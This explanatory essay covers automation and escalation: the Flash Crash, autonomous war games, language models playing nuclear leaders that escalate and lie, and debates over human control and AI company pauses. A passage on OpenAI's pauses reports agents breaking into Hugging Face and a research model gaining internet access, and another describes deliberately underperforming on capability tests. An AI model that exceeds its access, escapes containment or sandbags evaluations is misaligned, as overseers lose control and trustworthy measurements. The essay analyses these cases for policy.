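The crash began with one very large sale of E-minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by the staff of two American regulators, which says a mutual fund company used a program designed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale finished.

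| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 | It has sold about 35,000. Buy orders have fallen below 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software halts trading in E-minis |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices stabilise and then start to recover |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| 3:08 | E-minis are back near their price before the fall |

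High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within seconds, were among the first buyers. They avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling to one another. The official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, found that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. But the selling program aimed to sell 9% of trading volume regardless of how many willing buyers there were, so a burst of 27,000 contracts called for about 2,400 more sales.

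No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the fall as on the three previous days. Together, they and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

Software also ended the fall in E-minis, when the exchange's system stopped all trades for five seconds. Traders could still place or cancel orders during the pause. It was too short for anyone to find out why prices were falling, but long enough for buyers to return. Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

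The most obvious difference between the crash and a war is that the exchange could halt all the traders at once, whereas no authority can do the same to two navies. If only one navy's boats pause, the other's may sink them. Exchanges also cancelled many of the worst trades afterwards, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Finally, a crash tends to correct itself because low prices attract buyers, while losses in battle often make a side want to retaliate.

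In other ways the comparison exaggerates the danger. A trading program can sell billions of dollars' worth of contracts without moving, but boats have to travel and they run out of ammunition. The crash is a better guide to cyber operations, which involve no travel, and to forces already within range of each other.

### A war game with autonomous forces

In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which included a war game set in East Asia. In the game, China, the United States and US allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, gives a move-by-move account of the game.

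In a wargame, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic during an exercise near disputed islands, while China watched. China's AI then directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. After the blockade failed, China began a submarine campaign, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. In response, the United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard, causing the game's first deaths. China fired missiles at both fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

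RAND concluded from a wargame that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which happens when one side acts deliberately but the other treats the act as more serious than intended. The moves in the game are better evidence of misunderstanding than of speed. The AI's blockade confused the Americans but did not outpace them, and the first deaths came after the American and Japanese side had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable. This was also a single exploratory game, and other players might have acted differently.

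More usefully, RAND compared different mixes of people and machines. Escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can stop to think and losing a machine kills no one. It is most likely when machines make the decisions and people are exposed to attack. The American and Japanese side was closer to the safer arrangement, and China was closer to the more dangerous one.

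The disadvantage of the safer arrangement was that it left China to decide when to escalate. This resembles the two-player game, in which the side that keeps human approval does worse if its rival delegates. RAND also found that players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A commander might therefore switch to automatic mode to frighten a rival rather than to gain speed, even though this makes an accident more likely.

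### Language models as national leaders

Large language models let researchers run many more war games than human players have time for. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. He ran 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself.

On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from a menu that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. Occasionally the game replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew this was an accident.

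In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because the accident rule made an already extreme choice more severe. The menu also had eight options for giving ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of these options, even when they were losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

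GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently under a deadline. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. But the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

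The results also depended on which models played each other. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while two copies of Claude crossed the nuclear threshold by turn 4 and finished by turn 7. In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2's restraint encouraged other models to escalate. A military that tested its system only against a copy of that system could therefore get a misleading result.

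Older studies had found similar results, but with models that are now obsolete. Payne cites work from 2024 in which several models escalated in simple conflicts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations in which models accepted more civilian harm as the crisis went on.

### Why the models escalated

Researchers disagree about why models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from, which contains far more about threats and nuclear strategy than about backing down. League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect the rules of the war game. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had models play two nuclear-armed states in a border crisis. The models found ways to avoid war, even after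 one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, whereas Payne had them choose from a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. Payne's records give their explanation some support, because Claude justified one nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and an instruction in the scenario that "this opportunity may not come again".

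A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in 76 crisis scenarios, varying the country and the wording. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, but recommended actual use in under 2%. GPT-5.2 was in both this test and Payne's games, so the difference in results does not come only from testing different models.

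Part of the gap arises because each game contains many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives the two sides about 31 choices in total. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap, up to 95%, must come from something else, such as the goals in the scenarios or an opponent who retaliates. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions without an opponent, so their benchmark cannot measure how two systems provoke each other.

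The study found that the models were inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two governments that consulted the same model about the same crisis could therefore get conflicting advice by chance.

These simulations can't show how a deployed system would behave, because a military would add its own instructions, documents, tools and limits. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to test each finished system separately. There is also no public evidence that the drones or missile batteries that might meet in a real strait run on language models, so the simulations are more relevant to the advice a leader might receive than to weapons reacting to each other.

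They show even less about what a leader would do with that advice. A president might dismiss a recommendation to threaten nuclear war, or might take the idea seriously only because software had put it on a list. To find out, researchers would have to compare officials who received the advice with similar officials who did not. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players for comparison. League and Dawson point out that even human war games are an imperfect standard, because they push players to act more than real crises do.

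### Can autonomy calm a crisis?

Autonomy might also make war less likely, because losing a machine gives a country less reason to take revenge. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would kill an estimated 150 people and be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a crew had died. The drone was flown remotely, though, so the benefit came from having nobody aboard rather than from letting software make decisions.

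Rivals may, however, attack machines more readily because they expect a milder response. This happened in RAND's game, where China's attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. If destroying a crewed ship led to retaliation half the time and destroying an uncrewed one a tenth of the time, replacing crewed ships with uncrewed ones would reduce retaliation only if the enemy attacked the new ships less than five times as often.

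Faster warning could also have a calming effect. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If software cut the time needed to detect and assess a launch from 10 minutes to 2, a president would have 8 more minutes to decide. This is a good argument for faster analysis, provided that the warnings are no less reliable, and for keeping the decision with a person, because the extra minutes help only if somebody uses them to check the warning or call the other side. A government that used the faster warning to launch sooner would lose the benefit and give its rival a reason to hurry too.

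### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, though he later admitted he had not been certain. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

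A machine programmed to retaliate whenever the satellites reported an attack would have started a nuclear war. One that also waited for radar to confirm the launch would not have, so Petrov's case supports independent confirmation as much as human judgment. But Petrov did not need a rule written in advance to find the number of missiles suspicious. He also did not control any missiles, and his superiors could still have rejected a report that the attack was real.

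The argument for automatic missile defence does not extend to nuclear retaliation. An interceptor can stop an incoming missile, but a retaliatory launch does not stop warheads already in flight. A country whose submarines would survive the attack can wait and still retaliate. The pressure to launch within minutes comes mainly from fear of losing land-based missiles or the leaders who would give the order.

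Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated systems may make nuclear threats more credible, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. But the same loss of control would have been disastrous in 1983. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* describes the Pentagon's interest in automating more of its nuclear command system, partly for speed and accuracy.

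In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and gave neither country a way to verify the other's compliance. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some form of this commitment. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

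The commitment has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, notes the expiry in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) but thinks agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements. In September, American and Chinese security experts proposed building on the 2024 principle, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

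The principle leaves open how much a person must control. A separate RAND paper discusses Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 km/h and avoid defences by itself. At that speed, a voyage of 6,000 kilometres would take two and a half days. A person would decide to launch the drone, but underwater communication is difficult, so it might be impossible to call the drone back if the warning that prompted the launch proved false.

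The principle also does not cover the software that informs the decision. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts in the US–China dialogue warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a cyber operation, one government might have only minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it. A president who made that judgment from a single software-written assessment would satisfy the 2024 commitment but would have less independent information than Petrov had.

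## Rules and agreements that keep people in control

A rule requiring human approval changes a competitor's choice only if the competitor would do worse by breaking it than by obeying it. In the two-player game with *c* at 0.5, A gains 0.5 by delegating while B keeps approval. Suppose both have promised not to delegate, *q* is the chance that A's cheating is discovered, and *F* is what A then loses. A keeps its promise if *q* × *F* is greater than 0.5. If half of all cheating is discovered, a penalty just above 1 is enough. If only a tenth is, the penalty must exceed 5, which is more than the best payoff in the game. Once B has broken the promise, A gains 1.5 by doing the same, so the penalties must be three times as large.

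### The same drone with a different setting

New START allowed American and Russian inspectors up to 18 visits a year to count each other's missiles and warheads. Missile silos are large and take a long time to build, which makes them hard to hide. Inspecting a drone, however, proves little about whether it waits for human approval, because that can depend on one line in a settings file, and its camera, processor and motors may be identical either way.

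Inspectors who could read a drone's software would learn how that drone behaved on the day of the inspection, but its owner could load a different version after they left. Few militaries would show inspectors the code, because an enemy who understood it could work out how to fool the drone.

A treaty could instead ban drones with processors powerful enough to recognise a vehicle and so select it as a target, and inspectors could check the processors. But a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen needs much the same processor as one that searches for targets by itself. Ukraine and Russia both rely on pilot-targeted drones of this kind to get through jamming, so the ban would also take away a weapon whose target a human chooses.

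Investigators can learn more from a drone's missing parts than from the parts it has. The drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so investigators knew that nobody could have called them off. Finding an antenna on a captured drone would not have proved that somebody could.

### Sealed logs

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check human control of autonomous weapons without revealing military secrets. Their paper was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that campaigns for limits on such weapons. In one version, when an operator approves a strike, the console records the target's image and position, the time and the operator's identity. It then computes a hash of the record, a short code that would be completely different if anyone altered the record. The military keeps the record and immediately sends the code to a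 neutral body. If somebody later questions the strike, the military hands over the record, and inspectors compute the code again to see whether it matches.

The enemy can help check, because it knows where it was hit. It could pick 60 strikes at random and ask for the matching records. If 5% of all strikes had gone ahead without approval, the sample would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 1% had, the chance would be about 45%. Forging the missing records would be difficult, because the code must arrive before the strike and nobody can describe a target that the drone has not yet found.

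The weak point is the operator's console, where software could enter "approve" as soon as a drone with a working link sent back a picture, and the record would look the same as if a person had done it. A log also cannot prove that the approver had independent information, though it can record how long each review took. Those times would have settled the argument over whether Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

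Militaries would dislike telling even a neutral body when they were about to strike. Sending the codes once a day would hide the timing, but it would also give a dishonest military hours to write approvals after a strike. It is hard to imagine Russia and Ukraine agreeing to any of this during their war. Logs are more promising between rivals at peace who would both rather keep human approval but need evidence that the other is keeping it too, as in the assurance game.

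### Limits and inquiries

A limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search is easier to verify than a rule about who approves its targets, because it depends on physical features that inspectors can measure, such as the battery or fuel tank. Limiting search time also limits the area a weapon can cover. A drone flying at 100 km/h with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide can search 25 square kilometres on a half-hour battery, or 1,000 with fuel for 20 hours.

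A limit on target type is harder to check. A drone needs to recognise people to avoid bystanders or spare a surrendering soldier, so an inspector who finds that ability in its software might wrongly conclude that it targets people.

Limits can also reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose a rule allows drones that follow a chosen target and guns that shoot down missiles. Both sides then keep much of the benefit of automation, and a side that cheats might get a payoff of 3.3 instead of 4. If its rival keeps human approval, a side would then do best by keeping it too as long as *c* is above 0.3, rather than above 1 as before.

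Inquiries after an incident examine what a weapon did, so they avoid the problem of the hidden setting. They work badly when the force under suspicion investigates itself and controls the evidence, as happened after the Minab school strike.

### The Pentagon's senior review

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons twice. It exempts some, such as supervised defences against missiles. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They consider whether the design allows appropriate human judgment, whether the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and how the developers plan to test it. Lawyers also carry out a preliminary legal review.

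The second review comes before the military fields the weapon. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. By then the developers must have shown that the weapon meets the directive's requirements for testing, controls and training, including tests against an enemy who adapts. The lawyers also check the weapon again. A substantial change to the weapon's software, targets or surroundings can require a new approval.

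The review gives three senior people a reason to be careful, since their approval connects them to any disaster that follows. It also gives developers a reason to call a weapon semi-autonomous, because most semi-autonomous weapons don't have to go through the review. The label is easy to apply too broadly because it can depend on how crews will use the weapon, as it does with homing missiles.

The officials who must approve development also have other goals. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of them, and he negotiated for the Pentagon over its demand that Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review, though not the legal check, for urgent military need, and a commander who believes the country is losing a race is likely to see many needs as urgent.

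### What Congress requires now

Rivals cannot see any of this process, and Congress sees only part of it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to describe any change to the directive to the defence committees and explain his reasons. A later law requires a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes another reporting duty, which seems to cover waivers of the review and requires a description of the weapon, the rationale and the expected duration.

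These laws help Congress find out about changes but do not prevent them. The directive could soon become much looser. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

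### The 2026 defence bill

Days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. The military would have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets, and a central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

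Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft bill would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". This wording repeats the directive's standard, which does not require a person to approve each strike, so it is much weaker than a ban on killer robots. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the same bill would direct the department to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed".

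Some of the draft comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under the bill, the Pentagon's chief tester would have to certify each weapon that can attack without supervision, after a separate team had tried to jam and deceive it. The weapon's records would have to include what its operators did, in enough detail for investigators to review an attack. Operators could report concerns "without fear of reprisal", which supports the freedom to refuse that they need to act as a real check.

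Kelly modelled the repository on aviation, where crews report near misses so others can learn from them. It would cover any case where a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent, even if nobody fired. Such a repository might have collected the Patriot's misclassifications in testing before the Iraq war.

The bill also has large exceptions. It requires a way to return to manual control when an enemy jams the weapon, but only "when appropriate given system design". A drone that has lost its only radio link cannot return to manual control, so its designers could argue that the requirement does not apply.

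Kelly would also require new tests after every significant software update. If each update needed 3,000 trials without a failure, as in the earlier example of surrendering soldiers, monthly updates would need 36,000 trials a year. Testing on that scale is feasible only if most of the trials are simulations, and it conflicts with Hegseth's aim of using new models within 30 days of release. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for the office that would run the tests by two-thirds.

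The House version calls for guidelines on AI that recommends targets or would "materially influence" decisions to use force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive leaves this out. The guidelines would cover software like Maven even when an officer approves every strike.

None of these provisions is law yet. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only the committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Both chambers still have to pass the latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December.

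Provisions that a committee approves can still be dropped. The Senate committee's text, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), included a framework for military technology cooperation with Israel. Negotiators have since dropped provisions to integrate the two countries' forces more closely, according to *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026).

If the human-control provisions pass, they will bind only the United States. The draft allows autonomous weapons and mostly requires testing, records and a way to stop them. Testing lowers the chance of accidents, which an army wants whatever its rival does. A critic could still object that the United States would keep human approval and get a payoff of 0 while its rival delegates, but that objection would be much stronger against a law that required a person to approve every strike.

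### What the Geneva conference agreed

An international agreement could in principle bind both sides. On 21 November 2026, a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries did not decide whether the accord would be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of 2026.

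Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting those negotiations immediately. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. It attributes the weaker outcome mainly to Russia. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

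The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a text, including a country that already builds the weapons. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Supporters could write their own treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would probably be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would stay out, so in the game's terms it would bind the players least tempted to delegate. The treaty might still make the weapons harder to sell and embarrass armies that used them.

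### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Many supporters of new rules favour a two-part treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross set out an influential version in 2021. The first part would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people. The second part would limit the types of target other autonomous weapons may attack, and how long, how widely and on what scale they may operate. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require people to supervise them and be able to intervene.

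This proposal fits the arguments about delegation fairly well, because it allows guns that shoot down missiles and answers the objection that a machine should not choose a person to kill. Its limits on time and area are the easiest parts to check. Its prohibitions are harder to check, because predictability is a matter of degree and recognition software can be used to spare people as well as to attack them.

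The main case against a new treaty is that existing law is enough:

1. The laws of war already forbid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks with any weapon.
2. States already have to check that new weapons can comply, under a 1977 treaty or their own policies.
3. A weapon that cannot comply is therefore illegal already, and one that can comply should stay legal.
4. A new treaty would add nothing useful and might ban weapons that would spare civilians.

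Premise 1 is true. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because each state reviews its own weapons, usually in secret, and some hardly review them at all. The inference to the conclusion is also doubtful, because states disagree about how much human judgment existing law requires, and a vague duty lets each army interpret it to suit its own weapons.

The history of chemical weapons bans shows what a specific treaty can add. A 1925 agreement banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but many states kept large stocks. The 1993 convention also banned possession and sent inspectors to watch the stocks being destroyed. Autonomous weapons have no equivalent of a chemical sample, so inspectors under a similar treaty would have much less to examine.

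Even a non-binding agreement could help rivals in an assurance game if it defined what counts as a violation, because each side could then tell whether the other was complying. It would change very little in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have recently slowed parts of their own work, though no law required it. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). The company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

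OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes the company made after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI now runs its most advanced training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Managers must review a model before staff may use it and again before its release. These measures address the failures in containment and communication that led to the break-in.

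In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one of its most advanced) for research on making AI more capable. It will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

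In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. This is plausible if researchers can keep making progress during the delay. It also means that a pause slows AI development by much less than its length.

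Outsiders would struggle to confirm any of these pauses. A large training run needs many specialised chips and much electricity, so a complete shutdown would be easier to see than a change in a drone's settings. But a data centre that has stopped training can switch to serving customers and use just as much power, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing.

### Rules for all the leading companies

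In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. The law would require them to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices, and the government could block dangerous training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

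The inside evaluators would make cheating easier to detect, and the power to block training would serve as a penalty. A law would also remove much of the fear that a domestic rival will use the wait to get ahead, though it would not cover foreign companies. Amodei's suggested wait is four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own, as one would expect from a company willing to hold back further if its rivals must too.

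Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day. They want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

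Their suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate.

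A limit would reward companies for looking worse on tests, which they normally manipulate to look better. A developer could train a model to predict the test passages badly while keeping it good at everything else. Kaplan also expects the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. The limit would then change how companies race without slowing them much.

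An agreement between competitors to hold back products may also break competition law. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators tried to create an exemption for AI. An exemption could allow safety agreements, but a broad one could also let companies divide up the market, so it would have to cover only specified safety measures.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Asking for the means to slow down is a sensible first step because nobody can yet verify a promise to do so. Employees are also well placed to notice a secret training run, and they can more safely report one if the law protects them.

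### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, often to keep out smaller competitors. A law that costs $20 million a year to comply with would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20% from one with sales of $100 million. The established companies also know the most about AI and would probably help write the tests.

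Supporters can reply that the plan targets frontier developers and need not affect a small company using an ordinary model. The compulsory wait would disadvantage the leader most, because rivals could use the time to catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Their support makes it less likely that the idea benefits only Anthropic, though all four run large companies that might gain from a law that kept newcomers out.

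The strength of the charge therefore depends on details a law would have to settle, such as how large a model must be before the rules apply and who writes the tests. A high threshold and independent evaluators would answer most of the charge. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine those details closely, but it is not evidence that the risks are imaginary.

### Is restraint possible only when it is cheap?

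So far, most of the restraint has required little sacrifice. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days and came when the company had new evidence that continuing was dangerous. In the game's terms, *c* had risen, so pausing may have been in OpenAI's interest whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's training delay may set it back only a few days. Withholding new models from the public is probably a larger sacrifice, because customers can buy a rival's newer model instead.

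At least one company has kept its limits at great expense to itself. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons, but this doesn't show that such refusals keep human approval in place.

Longer pauses will probably stay rare while each company expects its rivals to keep racing, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. Several companies called for limits in the autumn of 2026, which is some evidence that they would accept common rules. A harder test would be whether one of them would finish a pause after another released a much better model.
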